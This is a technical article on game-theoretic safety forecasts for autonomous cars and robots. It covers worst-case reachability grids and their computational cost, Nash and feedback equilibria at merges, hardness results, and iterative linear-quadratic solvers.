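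Many planners use something closer to the top row. They compute the forward reachable set, which contains everywhere the other agent could be at each future time, and look for a path that avoids all of it. In the example, this set covers the whole width of the path by the second step, so the planner finds no way through. Leung and colleagues say that such planners are practical only over short horizons, because the set keeps growing and the plan ignores what the robot will observe later. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, says that planning a single fixed sequence of actions can quickly make predictions unrealistically conservative. A robot that plans for the worst case can therefore be much less timid than the freezing robots described earlier, as long as its forecast accounts for its own later responses.

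### Two ways to pay

Solving the game by checking every possible sequence of moves takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon. If the robot and the opponent each have five actions, there are 25 combinations per step and 25^20, or about 9 × 10^27, sequences over 20 steps. At a billion sequences per second, checking them all would take about 290 billion years.

Dynamic programming avoids this by storing values for states instead of sequences. A car that brakes and then steers may end up in almost the same state as one that steers and then brakes, and what can happen next depends only on the state. The computer lays a grid over the possible states, stores V at each grid point, and updates every point once per time step. With 31 points in each of four dimensions, the grid has 923,521 points, usually called cells. Checking 25 combinations per cell over 20 steps takes about 460 million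 evaluations, or half a second at the same speed. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of evaluations. The finished grid is the lookup table described earlier.

This method still takes too much computation, now because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The answer is also approximate, since the computer has to interpolate between grid points.

Engineers usually solve the continuous-time version of the game, which they call Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. As time steps shrink towards zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

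∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The minimum with zero stops a later recovery from cancelling an earlier failure, as the minimum with g(x) does in the discrete version. The solver starts from V = g at the end of the horizon and works backwards. The states where V is zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force a failure within the horizon.

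Leung and colleagues say this method requires the most computation of the reachability methods, but it handles any nonlinear dynamics and finds the exact set, apart from grid error. Bansal and colleagues note that it can represent unsafe regions of any shape, whereas some faster methods can represent only polytopes or ellipsoids.

### Counting the grid

Suppose four numbers describe each car: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Two cars then need eight. A collision depends on where the cars are relative to each other, not on where they are in the world, so the designer can measure the other car's position and heading relative to the robot. This leaves five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed.

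The state has to include both cars' speeds, because the difference between them doesn't determine how fast their relative position changes. If two cars are at right angles, their relative position changes much faster when both travel at 10 m/s than when both travel at 2 m/s, although the difference in speed is zero in both cases. Each other car adds four dimensions (two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for speed), and the robot's own speed adds one, so the state for a robot among k other cars has 4k + 1 dimensions.

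Relative coordinates can greatly reduce the number of grid cells a solver needs. *ConDR* (2026) uses a standard test problem in which one aircraft tries to avoid another, with three dimensions in relative coordinates and six in absolute ones. The solver for the relative version used 81 points per dimension, or about 530,000 cells. The same resolution in six dimensions would take 280 billion. The steerable car and free-walking pedestrian described at the start need six numbers in relative coordinates instead of nine.

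However, relative coordinates don't include the road's position. In some of Leung and colleagues' trials, the test car avoided the human-driven car by swerving smoothly out of its lane and beyond. Including the road edge in the same game would have added dimensions, so they handled it separately.

Even after this saving, the number of grid cells rises quickly with each car added. With 31 points per dimension, the grid has 2.9 × 10^7 cells for one other car, 2.6 × 10^13 for two, and 2.4 × 10^19 for three. Over a 30 m stretch of road, 31 points give only one point per metre. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 32 in five dimensions (one other car) and by 512 in nine (two other cars).

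### How fast the solvers are

Grid solvers have become much faster. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reported times for a desktop processor running 16 threads. A three-dimensional problem with a million cells took 0.56 seconds, and a four-dimensional one with 13 million took 19 seconds. A six-dimensional problem with only 25 points per dimension took 24 hours, and an older MATLAB toolbox couldn't solve it.

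In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) presented a solver for graphics processors fast enough to recompute V while the robot is moving. On a single workstation card, it solved the three-dimensional aircraft problem in 9 ms with 51 points per dimension. It solved a four-dimensional pursuit between two vehicles in 16 ms with 31 points per dimension and in 220 ms with 51. On a smaller processor designed for robots, the four-dimensional problem with 31 points per dimension took 54 ms.

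This speed is useful even when a precomputed table would fit in memory, because a robot that can recompute V many times a second can update its assumptions when the road turns icy.

Weekly and Bayen did not solve anything above four dimensions. The last column of the table below is extrapolated from their 16 ms result, assuming that each added dimension multiplies the time by 31. The memory column is for one copy of V at four bytes per cell.

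| Other cars | Dimensions | Cells | Memory | Extrapolated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.9 × 10^7 | 115 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 9 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 106 terabytes | 5 days |
| 3 | 13 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 98 million terabytes | 14,000 years |

The true times would probably be longer, because each cell needs more work as the number of dimensions grows, and even the five-dimensional grid would overflow the processor's 40 MB cache. The solver gets much of its speed from keeping the whole grid in that cache. The card has 20 GB of main memory, so the nine-dimensional grid would fill the memory of more than 5,000 such cards.

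With one other car, computing the table takes half a second, which is too slow for a control loop but fast enough to do beforehand. With two other cars, a processor a thousand times faster would cut the computation from five days to about eight minutes, but the table would still take up 106 terabytes.

Weekly and Bayen also demonstrated a fleet of six simulated drones fighting wildfires, in which the amount of computation does not depend on the number of drones. The solver works out which drone could reach each point on a map first, given the wind. This is a different problem from the safety game, so it does not remove the difficulty of handling more agents there. The solver's grid has only two dimensions, the point's coordinates, and each drone is a place on the map from which a front spreads outwards. The earliest arrival time at any point is the minimum of the drones' separate arrival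 times, and for identical drones this minimum satisfies the same equation as each drone's own solution. One run of the solver, which tracks whose front arrived first, therefore covers the whole fleet. Each update took 4 ms.

The shortcut works because no drone's travel time depends on what the others do. The equation includes the wind and the drones' cruising speed but has no term for drones avoiding, blocking or reacting to one another. In a collision game, taking the minimum over separate solutions gives the wrong answer. Suppose a robot car has another car on each side, and either might move into its lane. The robot can escape either car alone by steering away from it, so each two-car game has a positive safety value, and so does their minimum. But if both cars move in at once, the robot has nowhere to go. The robot must choose a single action that works against all the other cars at the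 same time, so V has to be a function of all the positions together.

The 2016 paper *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* also calls the joint game intractable for more than two vehicles. It notes that splitting the game into pairs can't guarantee safety when a vehicle has several conflicts at once.

Other sources roughly agree with Hsu and colleagues' limit of six dimensions for grids. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives the limit as typically fewer than six. Bui and colleagues could manage at most six on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. Leung and colleagues reached seven by using a very coarse grid, with 13 points in each position dimension and nine in each of the others. Their points were 2.5 m apart along the road, and the calculation still took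 about 70 hours on an eight-core processor.

A robot and two other cars make a nine-dimensional problem, which is well beyond all of these. Researchers can train neural networks to approximate V here, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports results on problems with up to 80 dimensions. Without a grid solution, however, they have no exact answer to compare the network with. *ConDR* includes a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, where computing a grid solution was not feasible.

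### The cost in caution

The second drawback is conservatism, which faster computers don't reduce. The minimum over d treats every response in D alike, however unlikely it is. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) calls its own worst-case set "inherently conservative" for this reason. In the merge, if the robot sticks to its plan, the driver behind can cause a collision by accelerating steadily at just under 0.5 m/s². Almost any realistic D includes that response, so the robot may start the merge only while it can still avoid a collision, for example by braking on the slip road.

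When there are several other agents, the forecast also allows for collusion between them. With two other cars, d consists of one response from each, and the minimum is taken over every combination, as if one hostile driver controlled both cars. For example, the car in front may brake hard just as the car alongside closes the gap the robot would have used. If each driver independently did their worst in one encounter in a thousand, both would do so in one in a million, but the robot has to leave room for it in every encounter.

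Drivers can produce such a combination without conspiring, because they often don't act independently. A dog that runs into the road could make the driver ahead brake and the driver alongside swerve. A designer who excludes coordinated bad behaviour to make the robot less timid may therefore also exclude some ordinary accidents.

Leung and colleagues tested how this caution affects a real car. A person used a joystick to drive a virtual car, while the test car drove itself on a track at around 8 m/s and tried to swap lanes with it. When the person swerved carelessly towards the test car, a controller that switched to the full fallback braked hard and swerved well outside its lane. When V was close to zero, the team's own controller restricted the planner to actions that would not reduce V. This controller was almost as safe by their measure and gave a much smoother ride.

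That improved how the robot responded to a threat, but the robot still reacted to threats that weren't there. In simulation, it could swerve just because the human's car was slightly off-centre in its lane. To keep the number of dimensions low, the team had described the human's car with only four numbers, and a car in that model can instantly change how sharply it is turning. The forecast therefore had to allow for sudden swerves that no real car could make.

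Simplifying the model to reduce computation made the forecast too cautious in some respects, but too optimistic about the robot. The forecast assumed that the test car could change its steering angle instantly, when turning the wheels from one extreme to the other took about two seconds. As a result, V fell below zero in the trials, which in theory should never happen to a robot that starts in the safe set and follows the fallback. In one case V dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, and a value of −0.3 corresponds to a predicted overlap of 30 cm between the two cars. A buffer large enough to make the robot act in time, given its slow steering, would have stopped it from swapping lanes even with a considerate driver. The proper fix is to add the missing variables, which would take the game to eight or nine dimensions.

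### Relying on others' good behaviour

The main argument for accepting this caution is that every other model relies on people behaving reasonably. If a forecast leaves out a response because it is unlikely, irrational or rude, the robot has no safety guarantee when somebody responds that way. Leung and colleagues simulated this with a controller that assumed the human's car would keep its current heading and speed. The controller updated that prediction at every step, but the cars still collided when the human's car curved into the robot's lane. The worst-case controller avoided the crash in the same situation. This single constructed case shows that frequent updates can't save a robot once it has reached a state where a collision is unavoidable, but it doesn't show how often predictions fail in traffic.

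The argument also applies to machines. *NeHMO* (2025), which concerns robot arms that share a workspace, treats the other arm in each pair as an adversary because its goals may conflict with the controlled arm's.

The argument is correct, but only for the responses in D. On many roads, no realistic D can include everything a hostile driver could do, because the forecast would then class an ordinary drive down a country road as unsafe. Suppose the robot is driving at 20 m/s on a two-lane road, and an oncoming car at the same speed is 40 m away. They will meet in one second. If the oncoming driver steers across the centre line with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², they will move 1.5 m sideways in that time. The cars' paths are only 1 m apart and the robot has 0.4 m of spare room beside the kerb, so it can't get out of the way, and braking would only give the other driver more time to reach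 it.

Leung and colleagues accept that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic. They suggest that when no action is safe, V should measure the collision's severity, for instance by its energy, so that the robot would choose a glancing blow over a head-on crash. In *Multi-agent interaction and enhanced safety in autonomous overtaking with backward reachability analysis*, Paparazzo, Doria Fragomeni and colleagues (2026) simulated overtaking with oncoming traffic and applied the worst-case constraint only near unsafe states. This gives the planner more freedom most of the time, but it does not change which states count as unsafe.

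In practice, designers of worst-case forecasts also count on some good behaviour. For example, they assume that oncoming drivers will stay in their lane, and leave the alternatives out of D. The method makes these assumptions explicit, as limits that other people can inspect and dispute, but it treats all behaviour within those limits as equally hostile. Oncoming drivers almost always stay in their lane because they don't want to crash either, and a zero-sum game can't represent a goal that both players share.

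## Self-interested responses and equilibrium forecasts

In a general-sum game, each agent has its own cost, which might combine delay, effort and the harm from a crash. One agent's gain need not be another's loss, so the game can represent a goal that two drivers share. The forecast assumes that every agent tries to minimise its own cost. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy.

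### Go or yield

Suppose a robot car and another driver reach a merge at the same time, and each can go or yield. Going first carries no penalty, and waiting for the other car carries a penalty of 2. If both yield, they lose time working out who should move, and each gets a penalty of 3. A crash gives each a penalty of 100. The table lists the robot's penalty first.

| | Other yields | Other goes |
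|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 0, 2 | 100, 100 |
| Robot yields | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |

If the other driver yields, the robot does best by going, and if the robot goes, the other driver does best by yielding. These choices therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and so does the reverse, in which the robot yields and the other driver goes. If both yield, either would do better by going, so that is not an equilibrium.

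In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability p, the robot's expected cost is 100p for going and 2p + 3(1 − p) for yielding. These are equal when p = 3/101, or about 3%, and by symmetry the robot also goes with probability 3/101. Both cars then wait in 94% of encounters and crash in about one in 1,100. The expected cost is 2.97 each, so both drivers would be better off if one of them always yielded.

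In a Stackelberg game, one agent (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees that choice and picks its best response. If the robot leads and goes, the other driver yields and the robot's cost is 0. If the robot yields instead, the other driver goes and the robot's cost is 2. The robot therefore goes, relying on the other driver to notice it and brake. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) describes this hierarchy as a common way to simplify the game, but cites earlier work in which it made the leader undesirably aggressive. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) adds that the hierarchy can make the other vehicles too cautious.

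A robot that plans for the worst case yields instead, because it could lose 100 by going and at most 3 by yielding. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) also has the robot commit first, but assumes that the person will then respond in the most harmful way within set bounds. Committing first can only hurt the robot in that game, whereas at the merge it gets the robot through first.

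### When drivers expect different equilibria

If the robot expects the equilibrium in which it goes first, and the other driver expects the one in which they do, both cars go and crash, even though each side has correctly computed an equilibrium and chosen a best response to it. A single planner controlling both cars would avoid this by picking one equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that even when agents have the same objective, treating them as one decision-maker hides the question of which of several equally good joint plans each agent will pick.

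The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of agents. Peters and colleagues simulated agents crossing an open space to reach their goals. With two agents, they found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. With three agents, they found eight kinds. In two of these, everyone moved around a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise, and each of the other six had a different order of passing. If every order still gives an equilibrium with five agents, there are at least 120 kinds.

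Engle and colleagues tested what happens when simulated robots follow different equilibria. When each robot kept to a fixed path, most cases ended in a collision. When every robot could observe the others and replan at each step, almost all scenarios still ended in a collision. This was a harsh test, because each robot kept choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself, as if both drivers at the merge always expected to go first. The result still shows that frequent replanning doesn't necessarily bring agents into agreement.

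Traffic rules solve part of this problem. With a give-way sign at the merge, both drivers know which equilibrium to expect. Engle and colleagues' planner similarly chooses the equilibrium with the lowest weighted sum of all the robots' costs. At a simulated intersection, changing the weights changed which robot crossed first. The method requires every robot to use the same weights, and the researchers acknowledge that a robot with a low weight may have reason to defect.

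Where there is no rule, the robot can try to infer which equilibrium people are following. Peters and colleagues' robot solves the game from many random starting points, compares each solution with how people are moving, and follows the one that fits best. In 100 simulated encounters among three agents, all the agents did better on their own objectives than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random. However, the simulated people followed equilibria of the same game the robot was solving, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people follow such equilibria.

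Tracking many equilibria also takes time. With three agents, Peters and colleagues tracked up to 50 candidate solutions, and updating each took just under 2 ms, or about 0.1 seconds for all 50. With five agents, they used 150 candidates and each update took 131 ms, so updating all of them would take 19.7 seconds. The average was 3.2 seconds because many candidates turned out to be the same equilibrium or were ruled out, but this is still far too slow for a moving car.

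*MultiNash-PF* (2024) reports a test in which a robot and a real person swapped places. The robot computed two equilibria in advance, one with both moving to their right and one with both moving to their left. It then measured the distance between the person's path and each equilibrium, and committed to one once the difference between the two distances passed a threshold. Four seconds into the ten-second encounter, the path clearly matched moving right. A car travelling at 8 m/s would cover 32 m in those four seconds.

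### Shared collision constraints

In the merge, a crash has a high cost. Designers can instead forbid it with a constraint, such as a minimum distance between cars. Each agent's allowed actions then depend on what the others do, and the solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its cost by switching to another strategy that satisfies the constraints.

A shared constraint can produce infinitely many equilibria. Suppose a robot car and another car meet on a narrow road and need another metre of sideways room between them. The robot shifts by *a* metres and the other car by *b*, with *a* + *b* at least 1. The robot minimises *a*² and the other car minimises *b*². If the other car shifts 0.3 m, the robot's best allowed move is 0.7 m. If the other car shifts the full metre, the robot stays where it is. Every way of dividing the metre between them is an equilibrium.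 Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, note that generalised equilibria may be non-unique and even "non-isolated", as they are here.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty can remove the ambiguity. If each car's cost also includes 10 times the square of the missing room, the only equilibrium is for each to shift 0.476 m. This leaves them nearly 5 cm short, because each car saves effort by incurring a small penalty. Raising the penalty to 100 times the square cuts the shortfall to 5 mm. A designer who uses penalties therefore has to set the distance larger than the car actually needs.

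### Whole paths or responses to every state

In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent chooses its whole sequence of actions at the start, and no agent can do better by switching to another sequence. In a feedback equilibrium, each agent has a rule that gives its action in every joint state at every step. With one agent and no surprises, both lead to the same path. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) explains that the paths generally differ when several agents have different goals, even if nothing unexpected happens.

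Suppose the gap between two cars is 6.5 m too small, and each car can adjust its speed to widen it over two steps. Each car minimises the sum of the squares of the distances it adds at each step, plus the square of the shortfall at the end, with all distances in metres. In the open-loop equilibrium, each car adds 1.3 m at each step. In the feedback equilibrium, each car adds 1 m at the first step and 1.5 m at the second.

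The cars do less at first in the feedback equilibrium because each plans for the other to respond to any remaining shortfall. At the last step, each car's best response is to make up a third of that shortfall. If the robot leaves an extra metre for later, the other car will make up a third of it. In the open-loop equilibrium, the robot treats the other car's second move as fixed, so it doesn't have this reason to do less at first.

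Now suppose the other driver is distracted and does nothing in the first step.

| | First step | Second step | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, as expected | 1.3 m each | 1.3 m each | 1.3 m |
| Feedback, as expected | 1 m each | 1.5 m each | 1.5 m |
| Open-loop, driver distracted | Robot 1.3 m | 1.3 m each | 2.6 m |
| Feedback, driver distracted | Robot 1 m | 1.83 m each | 1.83 m |

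The open-loop forecast predicts the wider gap, but its performance drops more when the driver does something unexpected. If the first step differs from the forecast, the planned second moves are no longer best responses. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) describes this as a lack of strong time consistency, a property that feedback equilibria have.

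A safety forecast has to cover what happens after somebody departs from the plan, so it needs a feedback equilibrium. Recomputing an open-loop equilibrium at every step lets the robot react to surprises, but each new forecast still leaves out how the other agents will react to later surprises. Engle and colleagues use open-loop equilibria anyway because they consider feedback equilibria too demanding to compute in real time.

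To compute a feedback equilibrium, the solver works backwards from the horizon, as in the worst-case game, but it needs a separate value function for each agent. This function gives the agent's total cost from each joint state onwards. At every state and step, adding each agent's immediate cost to its value at the next state defines a one-step game. The solver finds an equilibrium of that game and records each agent's cost at that equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the solver must choose one, and the choice affects the values at all earlier steps. Laine and colleagues note that if there is none, the earlier values are undefined.

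On a grid, this means storing one table for each agent. For a robot and two other cars, three tables of the size calculated earlier would take at least 318 terabytes. Laine and colleagues avoid the grid by looking for a single path that satisfies the conditions for a feedback equilibrium. But testing a path requires calculating how each agent's response would change if the state changed slightly. Those changes depend on how responses vary at later steps, so a forecast over 20 steps requires 20th-order derivatives. The researchers call exact solutions intractable for non-trivial games. Their approximation drops the higher derivatives, and they say its paths are likely to differ considerably from the true ones.

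### The linear-quadratic recursion

The higher derivatives vanish when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and there are no inequality constraints. Each agent's best response is then proportional to the state, and the solver can find an exact feedback equilibrium with ordinary matrix arithmetic. For N agents, the dynamics are

x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σⱼ Bⱼuⱼ(t)

Here the matrix A describes how the joint state changes if nobody acts, and Bⱼ gives the effect of agent j's action uⱼ. The cost to agent i at each step is xᵀQᵢx + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ, where Qᵢ penalises undesirable states and Rᵢ penalises effort. Agent i's value function is then also quadratic:

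Vᵢ(x, t) = xᵀPᵢ(t)x

Each agent therefore needs only one value matrix, Pᵢ, at each time step in place of a table over all states. The solver sets Pᵢ at the horizon from agent i's final cost and then works backwards. At each step, it looks for gain matrices Kᵢ, which give the responses uᵢ = −Kᵢx. Every agent's gain has to be the best reply to all the others, which requires, for every i,

(Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)Kᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ BⱼKⱼ = BᵢᵀPᵢA

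with each Pᵢ taken from the following time step. Every agent's equation contains the other agents' gains, so the solver has to solve them all together. It then combines the gains into a matrix F, which describes how the joint state moves when everybody responds, and updates each value matrix:

F = A − Σⱼ BⱼKⱼ

Pᵢ(t) = Qᵢ + KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ + FᵀPᵢ(t+1)F

F includes everybody's responses, so each agent's value matrix depends on what all the others will do.

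In the gap example, all the matrices are single numbers. A, B and R are 1 for both cars, Q is 0 before the end, and P is 1 at the end. The equation for the last step is 2K + K = 1, so K is 1/3, and each car makes up a third of the shortfall. F is also 1/3, so the new P is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. One step earlier, the equation is (11/9)K + (2/9)K = 2/9, so K is 2/13. Multiplying this by the 6.5 m shortfall gives the 1 m first move. The two cars have equal values of P only because their cost functions are the same.

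### How the matrix work grows

Suppose each agent adds a fixed number of variables to the joint state, so the state's size, n, is proportional to the number of agents, N. Calculating FᵀPᵢF takes two multiplications of n-by-n matrices, each requiring about n³ scalar multiplications. The work is therefore proportional to N³ for one agent and N⁴ for all N agents. If each agent also has a fixed number of controls, solving for the gains takes work proportional only to N³, so the value updates account for most of the work when N is large.

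With four state variables per agent, these products take about 10,000 multiplications per time step for three agents and about 166,000 for six. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by 16. On a grid with 31 points per dimension, adding one car multiplies the number of cells by more than 900,000.

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives an upper limit on the computation per time step that is proportional to N³n³, or to N⁶ if n is proportional to N. The two results are compatible because this limit assumes only that each agent has fewer controls than the joint state has variables. That allows the number of controls per agent to grow with N, whereas a car has the same steering and acceleration however many other agents are nearby.

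The fourth-power count also assumes ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes n³ operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is 2.25. That exponent would reduce the growth to about N^3.25 for very large matrices, but it is unlikely to help with the 12-by-12 matrices of a three-car game.

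Real traffic doesn't fit this model exactly, because cars steer in curves and a bowl-shaped quadratic cost can't represent the choice between passing someone on the left and on the right. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore solve a series of linear-quadratic games, each approximating the real game near the current path.

### How hard equilibria are to find in general

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents can randomise, but finding one can be difficult. Computer scientists describe this difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD. A typical PPAD problem has a huge network of points joined by one-way links, with at most one link into each point and one link out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for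 every network.

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game given as a cost table is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) summarises this result and adds that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for another class, FIXP. These worst-case results suggest that no fast method works for every cost table, but many tables are easy to solve, including the one for the merge.

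The result for cost tables applies directly to a robot that chooses from a list of candidate paths. If the robot and another car each have 100 paths, the table has 10,000 cells, and a computer can quickly check each one for an equilibrium in which neither car randomises. If none exists, the computer has to look for a randomised equilibrium, which is the PPAD-complete problem. With six cars in total, the table has 10^12 cells, and even filling it in becomes impractical.

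Engle and colleagues avoid filling in the whole table by building joint paths step by step and discarding those from which some robot would deviate. They check only deviations that bring the robot to the same state at the same time. On an open map with goals 7 m away, the search took 3.3 seconds for two robots and 396 seconds for three.

Other hardness results concern games that continue indefinitely and in which later outcomes count for less. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that finding an equilibrium in which each agent follows one fixed rule forever is PPAD-complete, and that it remains PPAD-hard even if the agents take turns. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that even some approximate versions are PPAD-hard to find when two agents take turns.

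Most safety forecasts have a finite horizon, so these results don't carry over directly. The agents' rules can change from step to step. If the agents take turns, the backward recursion only has to find one agent's best action at each state, which takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. If they move at the same time, it has to solve a one-step game at every state, but this is usually easy when each agent has only a few actions. The main difficulty is then the number of joint states.

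Peters et al. and Fridovich-Keil et al. say that finding global equilibria of continuous games is generally intractable. Linear-quadratic games are an exception, but adding inequality constraints can make them hard to solve. For example, suppose each agent's controls are non-negative numbers that add up to one, and its cost is a weighted sum of the products of its numbers and the other agent's. The numbers then behave like the probabilities in a randomised strategy, so a method that solved all such games quickly would also quickly solve every two-player game given as a cost table. Practical solvers therefore usually look for local equilibria, in which no agent can gain by making a small change to its strategy, though a driver might still do better with a larger change, such as passing on the other side.

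### Drivers who don't follow the equilibrium

The most serious objection to equilibrium forecasts is that they don't guarantee safety. In the merge, the robot going while the other driver yields is an equilibrium for any crash cost above 2. If the designer raises the crash cost from 100 to a million, the robot still forecasts a cost of zero for going, because a crash never happens in that equilibrium. But the robot should be more confident in the forecast before relying on it when the crash cost is higher. Going is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver also goes is below 3% for a crash cost of 100, or below about three in a million for a crash cost of a million.

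Real people deviate from equilibrium strategies, and their movements are difficult to model, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. Christie and Losey go further and say that people will inevitably depart from the robot's model, so their robot plans for the worst human response within bounds.

The robot also doesn't know other people's costs. Suppose the other driver believes that robot cars always brake in time, and so assigns a cost of only 1 to both cars going. Going is then that driver's best choice whatever the robot does, and in the only remaining equilibrium the robot yields. A robot that assumed the other driver's cost was 100 could go and cause a crash, even though both drivers acted rationally on their own beliefs.

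Modellers often address the first problem by assuming noisy rationality, in which people usually choose low-cost actions but sometimes make mistakes. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If every agent chooses this way and allows for the others' mistakes, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, one of the solution concepts Garrido-Merchán covers.

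Suppose the robot has visibly started to go. The other driver's cost is 100 for going and 2 for yielding, so they go with probability 1/(1 + exp(98β)). If β is 0.1, they go about once in 18,000 merges, and the robot's expected cost is 0.006. If β is 0.01, they go 27% of the time, and the expected cost is 27. Visibly yielding would cost the robot about 2.5 in either case, so its best choice switches from yielding to going when β rises past a value just under 0.04.

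This is more realistic than perfect rationality, but it assumes people rarely make mistakes with very high costs. If β is 0.04 and a crash costs 1,000, the model predicts the driver will make this mistake about once in 2 × 10^17 merges. But a driver looking at a phone isn't more careful when a crash would be worse. A robot should also allow for drivers who haven't noticed it, because their behaviour doesn't depend on these costs.

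Modellers also try to infer people's costs by searching for values that would make the observed movements an equilibrium. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games* does this from noisy and incomplete observations. It also gives examples in which the same costs lead to different paths in open-loop and feedback equilibria, so an engineer who assumes the wrong kind of equilibrium can infer the wrong costs. In the gap example, an observer would see each car contribute 1 m and then 1.5 m. An open-loop model with the same form of cost always predicts two equal moves, so no single penalty on effort would make it fit these observations.

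Inference takes time, and the robot may have to act before it knows what the other driver wants. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot several hypotheses about each agent's goals and constraints. As the probability of a hypothesis rises from 0 to 1, responsibility for avoiding a collision shifts from the hypothetical agent to the robot. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) has the robot prepare a separate plan for each possible intention.

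A robot that acts as soon as it is fairly sure of another driver's intention may still act too early. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the intention as settled once its probability passes a threshold that depends on the application, and gives 0.95 as an illustration. At the merge, a robot that is 95% sure the other driver will yield has an expected loss of 5 if it goes and 2.95 if it yields.

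A safer design uses the equilibrium forecast in the planner and a separate safety filter to check each action. The robot can then start to merge because it expects the other driver to yield, but only while it can still brake if they don't. Some designers also use a fitted game model to narrow the set of responses that the filter guards against. This makes the robot less cautious, but its safety then depends again on the model of the driver.

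## Faster solvers for equilibrium forecasts

Exact equilibria take too long to compute in a moving car, so practical solvers replace the game with an easier problem, such as a series of linear-quadratic games, a single shared optimisation, or a search over a fixed set of manoeuvres.

### Repeated linear-quadratic approximation

The solver that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published in 2019 starts from everyone's dynamics and costs, the current joint state, and a first guess at each agent's strategy. It then repeats four steps:

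1. Simulate the strategies forward to get a path for every agent.
2. Along those paths, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting game exactly with the backward recursion described earlier.
4. Move each strategy some of the way towards that solution, and return to step 1.

The solver stops when the paths hardly change. It outputs a path for each agent and gain matrices that give each agent's response to small departures from the path. A follow-up, *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), notes that the solver ran in real time on several three-player examples. It adds that such methods reach a local equilibrium if they converge, which does not establish that they will converge.

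A one-variable example shows how the result depends on the first guess. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the robot's path, and the robot passes y metres to the right, choosing y to minimise y² + 8exp(−y²). The first term penalises the detour and the second penalises closeness to the pedestrian. If the first guess is to pass 1 m to the right, successive quadratic approximations move it to 1.49 m and then 1.44 m, where it settles. A first guess of 1 m to the left ends at 1.44 m to the left. If the first guess goes straight through the pedestrian, the approximating curve opens downwards, so it has no lowest point and the solver needs an extra rule to continue.

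With several agents, the solver may also fail because the paths cycle without settling. If one car gains by closing a gap and the other gains by opening it, each update can make the other car's last move wrong. The standard version also can't enforce a minimum distance directly, so designers often penalize closeness instead.

### Monte Carlo linear-quadratic games

Christie and Losey's method for solving the worst-case game, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses the linear-quadratic approximation only as a starting point. The computer solves this approximation once, at the start of the interaction, and then alternates between two random searches that use the true dynamics and costs.

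The inner search makes random changes to the person's predicted actions and keeps those that raise the robot's cost. The outer search makes random changes to the robot's plan and keeps those that lower it. Both sometimes accept a change that worsens their own objective, with probability exp(−β × loss), which lets them escape local optima. With β = 10, a search accepts a loss of 0.1 about 37% of the time, and a loss of 1 about once in 22,000 attempts.

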